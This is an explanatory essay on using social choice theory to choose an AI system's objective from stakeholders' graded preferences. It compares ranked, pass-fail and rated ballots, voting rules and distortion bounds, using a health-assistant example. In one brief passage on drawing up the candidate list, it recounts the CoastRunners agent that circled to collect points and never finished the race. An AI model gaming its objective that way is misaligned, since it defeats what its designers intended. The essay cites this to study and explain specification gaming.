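# Choosing an AI system's objective from stakeholders' graded preferences

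## Setting up the decision: objectives, stakeholders and ballots

Anyone who builds an AI system has to decide what it should pursue. A chatbot, for example, could do whatever its user asks, or it could decline when doing so might hurt somebody. The people with a stake in the system often disagree about this. One way to decide is to list candidate objectives, ask every stakeholder how strongly they favour each one, and combine the answers by a rule fixed in advance. The answers are graded preferences because they have a strength as well as a direction. Rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision are the subject of social choice theory, a branch of economics and political philosophy. The field goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in eighteenth-century France. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951, and researchers have applied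 it to AI since at least 2017.

Asking stakeholders how strongly they support each objective is useful because it can reveal a compromise. Two camps with opposite favourites may both rate a third objective highly, but a vote that records only favourites would not show this.

A candidate objective can take several forms. It can be a written principle, such as one line of the "constitution" in constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model uses written principles to revise and compare answers. It can be a reward function, a formula or trained model that scores the system's outputs so that training can push the system towards higher scores. It can be a weighting of several goals, such as "safety counts twice as much as cost". *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) names accuracy, safety, fairness and cost as goals that a training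 objective may have to trade off. Or it can be a risk limit, a ceiling on expected harm below which the system is free to pursue something else. The Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, supported *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), on collective consent, under a project about aggregating safety preferences for AI systems.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, describe goals as economists do, as a ranking of outcomes from better to worse, sometimes with a number attached to each. They also distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues the goals of whoever operates it, from social alignment, where its goals take account of everyone it affects. A vote among stakeholders is an attempt at social alignment.

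### Why this is a social choice problem

Philosophers disagree about the correct ethics, and centuries of debate have produced no formal statement of ethical principles that a programmer could encode. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) starts from this problem and proposes a voting procedure instead. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion from political philosophy, arguing that the central task is to find principles that people can endorse as fair while still disagreeing about morality.

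Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) made the early general case in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They focus mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method leading AI companies have used to tune their chatbots. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and training steers the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Conitzer and colleagues ask which people do the comparing, in what format, and how developers should combine conflicting judgments. They argue that social choice theorists already have tools for answering these questions. At the end, they extend the argument from chatbot answers to the objectives of AI systems in general.

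Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that RLHF combines people's preferences even without a formal vote. When the people comparing answers disagree, fitting one reward model to their comparisons fixes trade-offs between competing values without anyone having stated them. In an idealised case, with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give each answer its own score, the result orders the answers as the Borda rule would. Under that rule, a candidate earns one point for each rival ranked below it on each ballot; in RLHF, the points also depend on how often each rival comes up for comparison. Borda may or may not be a good rule for this purpose, but a developer can end up using it without having chosen it.

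Bachmann and colleagues identify collective decisions at every stage of development, from whether to build a system at all, through the data and the model's architecture, to the training objective. They propose a framework but do not test it with real stakeholders.

Seth Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that society has no single aggregate view for an AI system to find, because the aggregate depends on three decisions that designers must make first: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Designers cannot leave these decisions to the AI, since any process for deciding who gets a vote has to begin with some people already having one. Women in the United States, for example, first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

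The choice of who has standing, meaning whose preferences count, can by itself change the outcome a great deal. In Baum's example, a self-driving car can drive fast to benefit its passengers or gently to benefit everyone else. One study he cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on the programming. If the car learns how to drive only from its passengers, the people who breathe the air outside have no say. People can also manipulate standing. Baum's later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers attempts to alter the society itself, through fertility policy or even genocide.

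Aggregation matters just as much. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three voting rules produce three different winners from the same 23 ballots. Four voters rank the candidates ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda rule gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Instant runoff, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices, removes C and then elects A by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs elects B.

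Baum concludes that the case for social choice is weak. His argument shows that voting cannot spare designers from making ethical decisions of their own. It is a weaker reason to prefer the alternatives to voting because, as Baum says, a designer who simply picks an ethical view faces similar questions about whom to count. If the designers have settled standing and each stakeholder on an agreed list has one ballot, measurement becomes the question of what to ask on the ballot, and aggregation the question of which rule to use to combine the answers.

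### Drawing up the list

The first practical step, before anyone votes, is to list the candidate objectives. A voting rule can choose a compromise only if it is on the list. If the only options are "follow instructions" and "minimise harm", even very detailed ballots cannot produce "follow instructions up to a point"; they can only show how far apart the two camps are. Whoever draws up the list should therefore look for intermediate candidates, such as several weightings of the same two goals, or one camp's objective with a cap on what the other camp fears most.

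Some intermediate candidates will be things nobody knows how to build. Gabriel notes that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, suits objectives that call for as much of something as possible. It may be harder to guarantee that a system trained this way respects rights. Engineers should check the list before stakeholders vote on it.

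Adding near-copies of an objective to the list can also split its supporters' votes. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group choosing a restaurant, with 52% preferring the Chinese one and 48% the Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed separately, its supporters may split 26% to 26%, and the Indian restaurant wins if only first choices count. Five versions of one objective that differ in the third decimal place of a weight could split its vote in the same way.

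Each entry should also describe what the system would do, since the name of an objective can be a poor guide to the behaviour it produces. Gabriel recalls an AI system that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its objective was to maximise its score, which sounds like winning, but it went in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

For an example to work with, take a health-information assistant, a chatbot that answers medical questions from the public. One hundred stakeholders have to choose among three objectives. Suppose a user asks the assistant for a five-day fasting plan:

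- **A, follow the user's instructions.** The assistant writes the plan.
- **B, minimise expected harm.** The assistant estimates whether answering, refusing or sending the user to a doctor would lead to the least harm, and does that.
- **C, follow instructions up to a harm limit.** The assistant writes the plan unless its estimate of the expected harm exceeds a stated limit.

The limit in C has to appear on the ballot, ideally with a few worked cases on either side of it. If the limit is vague, supporters of A may imagine one that rarely applies and supporters of B a strict one, and both groups may rate C highly while having different objectives in mind.

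When the limit is stated, 55 stakeholders rate A at 1, C at 0.8 and B at 0. The other 45 rate B at 1, C at 0.8 and A at 0.

### What each ballot records

A graded ballot records the number a stakeholder assigns to each candidate, while a ranked ballot records only the order in which the stakeholder ranks them. A pass-fail ballot, also called an approval ballot, records only whether the stakeholder finds each candidate acceptable, so its marks depend on the stakeholder's threshold for acceptability.

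| Stakeholders | Graded ballot | Ranked ballot | Pass-fail ballot, lenient line | Pass-fail ballot, strict line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | A 1, C 0.8, B 0 | A, then C, then B | A and C pass | only A passes |
| 45 | B 1, C 0.8, A 0 | B, then C, then A | B and C pass | only B passes |

The ranked ballots would look the same if all 100 stakeholders had rated C at 0.1. They show that C is everyone's second choice, but not whether it is a close or distant second. Pass-fail ballots with a lenient line show that C is acceptable to both camps, but not that each camp likes something else better. With a strict line, they look like a plain vote for favourites, and C gets no passes.

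You can get a ranking from a graded ballot by putting higher numbers first, but you can't recover the grades from a ranking. A pass-fail ballot shows where acceptability begins for a stakeholder, which the grades don't. A rating of 0.8 does not by itself mean "I could live with this", and a rating of 0 does not mean "never".

Stakeholders can grade options with words such as "good", "acceptable" and "terrible" instead of numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that such grades also give more information than a ranking, because calling one option good and the other acceptable differs from calling one good and the other terrible, even though the ranking is the same. However, the words don't specify how large the steps between grades are.

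Conitzer and colleagues want any ballot format to feel natural to the people using it, reveal what they value, and produce results that developers can use to train a system. Graded ballots reveal the most about what people value. Much of the data used in AI training is less informative than any of the three ballots, because in standard RLHF, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, each judgment typically records only which of two answers somebody preferred.

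### Choosing on the ballots alone

Graded ballots matter most when the decision-makers have no other basis for choosing, such as an agreed moral theory that would let them work out the answer or at least rule out some candidates. Without such a theory, they are combining people's preferences without claiming to weigh the moral considerations themselves. Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, call combining preferences social aggregation and weighing moral considerations moral aggregation.

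New evidence would help too, because a rating can be based on a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes two men who both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Their agreement is a bad guide to what they should do. Similarly, stakeholders might all rate C highly because one camp expects the assistant to overestimate harm and the other expects it to underestimate harm, and the ballots alone would not show these conflicting expectations.

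The decision-makers also have no outside measure of who has more at stake. A patient with a rare disease may depend on the health assistant far more than someone who consults it about a cold. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when stakes differ, weighting each vote in proportion to the voter's stake maximises total benefit in a choice between two options. Applying that result requires a way to measure the stakes. Bachmann and colleagues would have a separate democratic decision set the weights of different groups, perhaps through a council with expert advisers. Without such a decision, every ballot counts the same, and the numbers stakeholders write on their ballots are the only evidence of how much they care.

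The last thing missing is further discussion. Some political theorists think discussion leads people to see an issue along one shared dimension, so that they at least agree which option lies between which. Comparisons of preferences before and after organised deliberation are consistent with this, though the encyclopedia's author asks for more evidence. Such discussion might create a compromise by bringing people who disliked C to like it, whereas graded ballots can only reveal a compromise that already exists. One already exists in the health assistant's case, since both camps rate C at 0.8 before anyone has tried to persuade them.

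Recording fixed preferences hides how much each stakeholder would lose by giving way, because the ballot shows only their favourite, order or pass-fail line. On a ranked ballot, a supporter of A who would give up only a fifth of the scale by accepting C looks the same as one who would give up nearly all of it. "Fixed" describes the record, so replacing the ranking with ratings changes what the ballot shows without changing anyone's preferences.

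### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension

Ranked ballots have another problem, which is older. Suppose three stakeholders rank objectives X, Y and Z. The first hands in XYZ, the second YZX, the third ZXY. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so majority voting goes round in a circle. Condorcet described this in 1785. Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better, and proved that none can meet five conditions at once:

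- The rule accepts any combination of rankings that people might hand in (unrestricted domain).
- It always returns a ranking of the candidates, perhaps with ties, and never a circle (social ordering).
- If everybody prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y (weak Pareto).
- No single person's preferences prevail every time, whatever the others want (non-dictatorship).
- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how people order X and Y, and not on where they put Z (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

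The theorem holds whenever there are more than two candidates. Familiar voting methods usually break the last condition. Suppose one voter ranks four candidates WXYZ and two other voters rank them XWYZ. The Borda rule gives X 8 points and W 7. If the first voter moves X to the bottom, X drops to 6 and W wins, although no voter has changed their mind about whether W is better than X.

In each pair of objectives, the health assistant's stakeholders prefer one to the other by 55 to 45, and these majorities do not form a cycle. However, the stakeholders' rankings do not record the 0.8.

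Arrow left such numbers out on purpose, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's strength of preference to another's. A rule that works on grades falls outside his theorem. One such rule ranks candidates by their median grade. With an odd number of voters, it meets all five conditions, restated for grades. It satisfies independence because a candidate's median depends only on the grades people gave to that candidate. Arrow came round to the idea of grading late in life. In a 2012 interview, he said that letting voters sort candidates into a few classes, from very good to bad, was a possibility that his theorem did not include.

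Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that no rule meets the five conditions, however exact the ratings, if they measure strength of preference within each person but nobody can say how one person's units compare with another's. Under this assumption, multiplying all of one stakeholder's ratings by ten, or adding five to each, changes nothing real, so the rule should return the same result as before.

Independence requires the rule to order X and Y using only their own ratings. A stakeholder who rates X 0.9 and Y 0.8 has a slight preference for X, but subtracting 0.8 from both ratings and multiplying by ten gives 1 and 0, an extreme preference. If shifting and stretching the ratings make no difference, the rule must treat these two cases alike. It can then use only which rating is higher, which is the information in a ranking, so Arrow's theorem applies. Verbal grades have a similar weakness. Morreau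 showed in 2016 that when people may differ widely in what they are willing to call "good", their grades contain no more information than rankings do, and a result close to Arrow's holds.

Using people's ratings to make the decision therefore requires some comparison between people, but a partial comparison is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several kinds that would each make a rule possible, including a shared unit of gain and loss and a shared zero point. The total-rating rule, which chooses the candidate with the highest sum of ratings, needs the shared unit because it counts the 0.2 that a supporter of A gives up by accepting C the same as the 0.2 that a supporter of B gives up. Both camps rated the candidates from 0 to 1, but that alone does not make the two amounts equal, so the decision-makers will have to adopt and defend a common scale that does.

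## Finding out whether graded ballots would reveal a compromise

In the health assistant's case, 55 stakeholders want the assistant to follow instructions (A), 45 want it to minimise harm (B), and all 100 rate the middle objective (C) at 0.8. Most familiar voting rules choose A. If stakeholders name only their favourites, A wins by 55 to 45 and C gets no votes. Instant runoff eliminates C first and ends with the same count. A also beats each of the others by 55 to 45 in pairwise majority voting. C comes closest to winning under the Borda rule, but A still wins with 110 points, against 100 for C and 90 for B.

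C wins under the total-rating rule, with 80 against 55 for A and 45 for B. A's supporters each rate C 0.2 lower than A, which lowers the total by 11. B's supporters each rate C 0.8 higher than A, which raises it by 36, so C leads A by 25.

### The same rankings with a different best choice

Now suppose everyone rates C at 0.3 instead. The rankings stay the same, and so do all results that depend only on them. The totals become 55 for A, 45 for B and 30 for C, so A wins under the total-rating rule.

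No ranked rule can distinguish these two cases, because the rankings are the same in both. A rule that picks A in both cases falls 25 short of the highest total when everyone rates C at 0.8, and a rule that picks C in both falls 25 short when everyone rates C at 0.3. This argument depends on the total being the right thing to maximise and on one person's 0.3 meaning the same as another's.

Developers who train AI systems on comparisons face the same limit. Most of the methods Halpern and colleagues survey use only the share of people who prefer one answer to another. If A, B and C were three chatbot answers and the 100 stakeholders were the raters, 55% would prefer A to B, 55% A to C and 55% C to B, whether they rated C at 0.8 or 0.3. Comparisons can reveal something about how strong preferences are if people choose less consistently between answers they like about equally, but not if each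 rater always picks the answer they prefer. Conitzer and colleagues mention variants of RLHF that ask people to score answers, and those scores could show whether raters put C at 0.8 or 0.3.

### How highly the camps must rate the middle

Let p be the larger camp's share of the stakeholders, so p is at least one half. The larger camp rates A at 1 and B at 0, the smaller camp does the reverse, and everyone rates C at v. The average ratings are therefore p for A, 1 − p for B and v for C. The total-rating rule picks C exactly when v > p. If v equals p, A and C tie.

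Counting gains and losses leads to the same condition. If C is chosen over A, each member of the larger camp loses 1 − v and each member of the smaller camp gains v. The total gain exceeds the total loss when (1 − p)v > p(1 − v), which simplifies to v > p.

With 55 stakeholders in the larger camp, C needs a rating above 0.55. With an even split, it needs a rating above 0.5, and with a split of 90 to 10, above 0.9. The required rating rises with the size of the majority because more people give something up and fewer gain.

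This also explains why Borda picks A. Halving its 2, 1 and 0 points gives the total-rating rule with every second choice rated 0.5. Because a majority's share is always at least 0.5, C cannot win here under Borda, however much people like it.

Adding D, a slightly worse version of C that everyone ranks just below it, reverses that result. Borda now gives C 200 points, A 165, B 135 and D 100, so C wins, and it would still win if everyone rated it at 0.3. Halpern and colleagues describe sensitivity to near-copies as a well-known weakness of the Borda rule, one that reward models may inherit.

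The two camps will rarely rate C the same. If the larger camp's average rating of C is a and the smaller camp's is b, C wins when pa + (1 − p)b > p. Ratings can vary within each camp, since only the averages affect the total. In the health assistant's case, if A's supporters rate C at 0.8 on average, C wins as long as B's supporters give it an average above about 0.24.

C can even win when most stakeholders dislike it. Suppose A's 55 supporters rate C at 0.3 and B's 45 supporters rate it at 0.95. C's total is 59.25, which beats A's 55, but A's supporters rate C 0.7 below their favorite, while B's supporters rate it only 0.05 below theirs. It would be odd to call this a compromise. Whoever runs the vote should look at each camp's average rating as well as the total.

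Heitzig and Simmons (2010), in *Some chance for consensus*, use a test that considers each stakeholder separately. In their example, six voters favour A, four favour B, and all ten like C almost as much as their favourite. Under majority vote, the six have no reason to accept C, because they can get A. Heitzig and Simmons therefore compare C with a lottery that picks the favourite of a randomly drawn voter, here A with 60% probability and B with 40%. They call C a potential consensus if everyone prefers it to the lottery.

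For the health assistant, that lottery is worth 0.55 on average to a supporter of A and 0.45 to a supporter of B. If everyone rates C at v, A's supporters are the harder ones to satisfy, and they prefer C when v > p. This is the total-rating condition again, but the two tests can disagree when the camps rate C differently:

- If A's supporters rate C at 0.3 and B's supporters at 0.95, C has the highest total, but A's supporters would rather have the lottery.
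- If they rate it at 0.58 and 0.48, everyone prefers C to the lottery, but A has the higher total, by 55 to 53.5.

Camps may also see some merit in each other's favourites, which makes it harder for C to win. If each camp rates the other's favourite at u instead of 0, A's average rises to p + (1 − p)u. With C at 0.8, C still wins by 0.8 to 0.775 when u is 0.5, but loses to A by 0.82 to 0.8 when u is 0.6.

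With more than two camps, p is the share of the largest camp, which can be small. Suppose there are five camps of 20 stakeholders each, and all stakeholders rate their own camp's favourite at 1 and the other camps' favourites at 0. Each favourite would total 20. A middle candidate that everyone rates at 0.25 would total 25 and win, even though nobody rates it highly.

Some compromises appeal to only some of the factions. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, describe three factions with separate favourites, an option Y that two of the factions like almost as much as their own, and an option Z that all three like. Suppose the factions have 45, 30 and 25 members. If the first two rate Y at 0.8 and the third rates it at 0, Y totals 60 and beats the largest faction's favourite, leaving 25 people with an objective they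 rate at 0. If Z is also on the ballot, and the first two factions rate it at 0.75 and the third at 0.9, Z totals 78.75 and wins. This example assumes honest ratings, but a faction can gain by underrating a compromise it likes.

### Where the pass-fail line falls

In a pass-fail vote, A wins 55 to 45 if the pass mark is above 0.8. If stakeholders pass every option they rate 0.5 or higher, C wins with 100 passes. C would still get 100 passes under that rule if everyone rated it 0.5, although A would then have the higher total rating, 55 to 50.

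In this example, a line just above p would always give the same winner as the total-rating rule. Stakeholders could draw it there only if they knew the sizes of the camps beforehand. The number of passes would also roughly match the total rating if people's lines were spread evenly between 0 and 1. About 80 of the 100 people would then pass C if they all rated it 0.8, and about 50 if they all rated it 0.5. But nothing ensures that people's lines will be spread evenly.

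Frank and Peters (2026), in *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls*, note that a ranking does not determine a correct approval ballot, because a voter could sincerely place the cutoff after any candidate. They propose setting the cutoff with a poll of first choices. Each voter approves candidates from the top of their ranking down, and stops once a given share of voters have one of the approved candidates as their first choice.

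The method is meant to limit the worst-case loss, but it does not find C here. With the share set at one half, A's supporters stop at A, which already has 55% of first choices. B's supporters have to pass all three options, because B has only 45% and C adds no first choices. A gets 100 passes, and B and C get 45 each. Changing the share would not make C the sole winner, because any voter who passes C must also pass A and B.

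### When rankings favour a weak middle

Rankings can also make a middle candidate look better than it is. Suppose 40 stakeholders rank the candidates ACB, 40 rank them BCA, and 20 put C first, split evenly on whether A or B comes second. C beats both A and B by 60 to 40. Under Borda, C gets 120 points and A and B get 90 each.

But suppose everyone rates their first choice at 1, their second at 0.1 and their last at 0. Then A and B total 41 each and C totals only 28, so the total-rating rule needs a tie-break between A and B. If s is the rating people give their second choice, C totals 20 + 80s, while A and B each total 40 + 10s. C wins only if s is above 2/7, or about 0.29. Borda in effect sets s at 0.5, so it picks C.

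Condorcet voting elects the candidate that beats every other in pairwise contests. A primer from the Center for Effective Government recommends it partly because it favours the middle ground over two opposed extremes. Here it chooses the middle candidate, C, although 80 of the 100 stakeholders like C barely more than their last choice. But in the health assistant's case, it does not choose a middle candidate that everyone rates at 0.8.

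Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours broad acceptability over strong support. A classic criticism is that this favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others strongly oppose. They also report that many AI developers reduce the comparisons for each pair of answers to a majority verdict before training. In an idealised setting, this ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win, and C would come first by that measure too.

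### What other rules count as a compromise

Social choice theorists have designed several rules to find compromises from rankings alone. *Compromise Rules Revisited* (Merlin, Özkal Sanver and Sanver, 2018) describes a trade-off between the quantity and quality of support for a decision. Quantity is how many people back it, and quality is how far down their rankings you have to go to find that many backers.

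Murat Sertel introduced the majoritarian compromise in 1986. Under the definition in *Social acceptability and the majoritarian compromise rule* (Diss, Gassi and Moyouwou, 2022), you count first choices, add second choices if no candidate has support from at least half of the voters, and continue down the rankings until one does. If several candidates reach half at the same step, the one with the most support wins. For the health assistant, A has 55 first choices, so it wins at the first step. If first choices were split 50–50 between A and B, they would tie and C would still not be considered.

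*The majoritarian compromise is majoritarian-optimal and subgame-perfect implementable* (Yilmaz and Sertel, 1999) shows that the rule never picks a candidate that more than half of the voters rank last. That protects a majority from getting its last choice, but it doesn't protect the 45 stakeholders who rank A last.

Diss and colleagues compare the majoritarian compromise with a standard called social acceptability. A candidate meets the standard if at least as many voters rank it in the top half as in the bottom half. With three candidates, second place counts as neither half. A meets the standard by 55 to 45, and C meets it at 0 to 0 because every voter ranks it second. The rule's winner always meets the standard when the number of candidates is even. With three candidates and an even number of voters, Diss and colleagues could guarantee this only for up to eight voters.

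*Fallback Bargaining* (Brams and Kilgour, 2001) describes a procedure in which all the bargainers move down their rankings together until they reach an alternative acceptable to everyone. This compromise is the candidate whose lowest position on any ballot is highest, and it need not be the first choice of a majority. The health assistant's stakeholders reach C at the second step, and would do so even if they all rated it at 0.01, because the procedure uses only their rankings.

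Unanimity is also easily broken in a large group. If one of A's supporters moved C to last place, the search would continue to the bottom of the list and all three candidates would tie. De Clippel and Eliaz (2009) list several other names for the rule, including "unanimity compromise" and "Rawlsian arbitration rule".

An equal-loss rule picks the candidate for which everyone moves as nearly as possible the same number of steps down their own ranking. C is one step down for everyone, while A is the first choice of 55 stakeholders and two steps down for the other 45. Evenness alone would also allow a candidate that everyone ranks last, so the rule first removes any candidate that is worse than another for everybody. Borda and pairwise majority do not guarantee an equal-loss result, and neither does fallback bargaining under many reasonable measures of how uneven the losses are.

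The table shows what these rules choose in the health assistant's case at three ratings of C, and in the example with groups of 40, 40 and 20.

| Rule | C at 0.8 | C at 0.5 | C at 0.3 | 40–40–20 example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | A | A | A | A and B tie |
| Pairwise majority | A | A | A | C |
| Borda | A | A | A | C |
| Majoritarian compromise | A | A | A | C |
| Fallback bargaining | C | C | C | C |
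| Equal loss, in ranks | C | C | C | C |
| Pass-fail, half or more | C | C | A | A and B tie |
| Total rating | C | A | A | A and B tie |

Fallback bargaining and the equal-loss rule choose C when everyone rates it at 0.8, but they also choose it at 0.3, when both camps would do better on average by tossing a coin between A and B. Supporters of these rules can correctly reply that a ranked rule does not require comparing how strongly different people feel. However, the equal-loss rule treats one step down one person's ranking as equal to one step down another's, even though the steps may represent very different losses.

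### When grading adds nothing

Graded ballots take more effort than voting for a favourite, and sometimes they lead to the same choice. This can happen when the list has no middle candidate. If the only options are A and B and everyone uses the whole scale, each ballot gives 1 to the preferred option and 0 to the other, so each option's total is the number of people who prefer it. If people use only part of the scale, the grades might suggest that the minority cares more, but neither option is a compromise.

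Grading also adds little when almost everyone has the same favourite. If 95 of 100 stakeholders favour A, C needs a rating above 0.95 to win, and even a rating of 1 would raise the average by only 0.05. If a share p of stakeholders favour A, a middle candidate can improve on A by at most 1 − p per person. For the health assistant that limit is 0.45, and C, rated 0.8, improves on A by 0.25.

In the remaining case, all camps dislike the list's middle candidates. If everyone rates C at 0.3, the total-rating rule picks A, just as a vote for favourites would.

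The organisers can see from the list whether there is a middle candidate, and they can find p by counting first choices. To find out whether the camps like the middle candidate enough, they can ask a small sample from each camp to rate all the options. They multiply each camp's average rating of C by that camp's share of the stakeholders and add the results, then do the same for A and compare the two totals. If the sample gives 0.8 for C and 0.55 for A, a full graded vote will probably choose C. If it gives 0.57 and 0.55, the difference is too small to predict the winner, and only the full vote can settle it.

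## Deciding whether a ranked or pass-fail vote is enough

Rankings and pass marks are easier to collect than ratings, so organisers may be willing to risk a somewhat worse objective to use them. To decide, they need to know how much worse the objective could be. Procaccia and Rosenschein proposed a measure of this in 2006, called distortion. To calculate it, you consider every set of ratings that could have produced the ballots and find the one in which the chosen candidate does worst relative to the best candidate. Distortion is the highest total rating in that set divided by the chosen candidate's total. A value of 1 means the choice is certainly the best on the list, and a value of 2 means another candidate might have twice its total. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, define the distortion of a voting rule as the highest distortion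 it can produce on any set of ballots.

### What the health assistant's ballots leave open

Suppose the organisers have only the rankings, and C is second on all 100 ballots. If everyone would rate their favourite at 1 and their last choice at 0, A's total is 55 and B's is 45, but C's could be anything from 0 to 100.

If the organisers pick A, the worst case is that everyone likes C as much as their own favourite. C then totals 100, and the ratio is 100/55, or 1.82. If they pick C, it might be worthless to everybody, so the ratio has no upper limit.

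A lottery between A and C gives a better guarantee than choosing either outright. Suppose the organisers draw A with a probability of about 69% and C with about 31%. If C totals 0, the expected total is about 38, and A's 55 is 1.45 times that. If C totals 100, the expected total is about 69, and C's 100 is again 1.45 times that. Changing the probabilities in either direction makes one of the two cases worse, so 1.45 is the best guarantee available from these rankings.

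More generally, if the larger camp has a share p of the stakeholders, picking its favourite can give a ratio as high as 1/p, while the best lottery keeps it to at most 2 − p. These limits are 2 and 1.5 for an even split, and 1.11 and 1.10 for a 90 to 10 split. In the second case, relying on rankings alone loses little, and the lottery is barely better than picking the larger camp's favourite.

The lottery's guarantee applies to the average over possible draws. If the draw picks C and everyone turns out to hate it, the stakeholders must still use it. Organisers who are making a single choice that will last for years may reasonably prefer the certain 1.82.

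Pass-fail ballots can narrow the range of C's possible totals if everyone uses the same cut-off. Suppose the ballot asks people to pass every objective they would rate at 0.5 or higher, and all 100 pass C. C's total is then at least 50. Each stakeholder fails exactly one objective, which must be the one they rate at 0, so A cannot total more than 55. Picking C therefore risks a ratio of at most 55/50, or 1.10, and the organisers can work this out without the rankings. If people choose their own cut-offs, the organisers learn much less from 100 passes, because C's total could still be close to 0.

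Mixed results are harder to use. If 70 people pass C and 30 fail it, C's total could be anywhere from 35 to just under 85. Picking A risks a ratio of about 1.55, and picking C risks 1.57. C becomes the safer choice at 71 passes. Neither choice is very safe at that point, and ratings would help most there.

These ratios also depend on what a rating of 0 means. If the scale ran from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, A would total 155 and C at most 200. The ratio for picking A would fall from 1.82 to 1.29, even though the possible loss would still be 45 points. The total-rating rule requires only a shared unit, but distortion also requires a meaningful zero, such as "no better than having no assistant at all". If nobody can say what zero means, the possible loss in points is the better guide.

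### How the risk grows with the list

Most general results use a different convention, in which each person's ratings add up to 1, so people can be nearly indifferent between their first and last choices. A's 55 supporters might rate all three objectives at a third while B's supporters give the full 1 to B. A would then total 18.3 and B 63.3, a ratio of 3.45. The same ballots gave a ratio of 1.82 for A when everyone used the whole scale.

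When each voter's ratings add to 1, choosing the candidate with the most first places from m candidates has a distortion of at most m². Anshelevich and colleagues sketch the proof. The winner is the favourite of at least 1/m of the voters, and each of those voters rates it at 1/m or more, so its average rating is at least 1/m². No candidate's average can exceed 1, so the highest average is at most m² times the winner's.

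Other rules for picking a single winner from rankings can improve on this only by a constant factor. The survey gives an example where all of them can do badly. Most of the candidates are each ranked first by a small group of voters, all equal in size, and two other candidates share all the second places. The rule may pick a first choice whose few supporters barely care who wins, or a second choice that is worthless to nearly everyone who ranked it there. In either case, a second choice that the rule didn't pick could be worth a half to half the voters. With ten candidates, this example gives a ratio of about 20, and the general limit is 100.

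The Borda rule has no limit under this convention, as the near-copy D from the previous section shows. With D on the list, Borda picks C, and would do so even if all 100 stakeholders gave their whole rating to their favourite and nothing to C.

Lotteries reduce the worst case to about √m, or roughly 3 for ten candidates. Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues (2023), in *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*, report that this rate is the best possible for rankings. Boutilier and colleagues had earlier found a simple lottery that comes close to it. Half the time, it picks a candidate at random with equal chances. Otherwise, it picks each candidate with probability proportional to a score that counts 1 for each first place, 1/2 for each second, 1/3 for each third and so on. If everyone uses the whole scale, this lottery would guarantee a ratio of about 1.57 on the health assistant's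 rankings, close to the 1.45 of the lottery designed for that case.

Pass-fail ballots with a known cut-off can do better than rankings. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris, 2026) studies ballots on which people sort candidates by one or more cut-offs that are the same for everyone. When choosing one winner from m candidates, the worst-case distortion grows like m with a single cut-off, compared with m² for complete rankings. The paper's rule credits each candidate with the lowest rating its mark allows and picks the highest total. With t well-spaced cut-offs, the rule's distortion is at most 2(2m)^(1/t). For ten candidates, that is 40 with one cut-off, 8.9 with two and 3.6 with five. A ballot with five cut-offs is close to a graded one, since it sorts candidates into six classes.

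However, each cut-off is a share of the total value a stakeholder sees in the list, so they have to judge whether, say, an objective accounts for a twentieth of that total. Few people think this way, and the guarantee assumes they judge correctly.

Another option is to collect rankings and add a few rating questions. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019) showed in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* that if each person rates the top k of m candidates in their ranking, and the organisers pick the candidate with the highest total rating, the distortion is at most 1 + (m − 1)/k. For ten candidates, this bound is 10 with one question per person and 4 with three.

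Binary search works better on long lists. For each person, the organisers look for the lowest-ranked candidate worth at least a fixed fraction of the favourite. They ask about a candidate near the middle of the ranking, then move up or down depending on the answer. Once they find the candidate, they credit everyone ranked between it and the favourite with its rating. Repeating the search with different fractions gives more precise estimates. With m candidates, asking each person a number of questions proportional to log m reduces the distortion to about √m, and a number proportional to log² m reduces it to a level that does not grow with m. If the answers are wrong by a limited factor, the distortion rises by a constant factor but depends on m in the same way.

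The table shows how the worst case grows, leaving out constant factors.

| What each person reports | Choosing one candidate | Choosing by lottery |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking | m² | √m |
| Pass-fail at one known cut-off | m | √m |
| Marks at t known cut-offs | m^(1/t) | m^(1/(t + 1)) |
| A ranking and one rating | m | – |
| A ranking and about log m ratings | √m | – |
| A ranking and about log² m ratings | constant | – |

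The first three rows assume that each person's ratings add up to 1. The results for rating questions do not require this, but they assume that one person's answers can be compared with another's.

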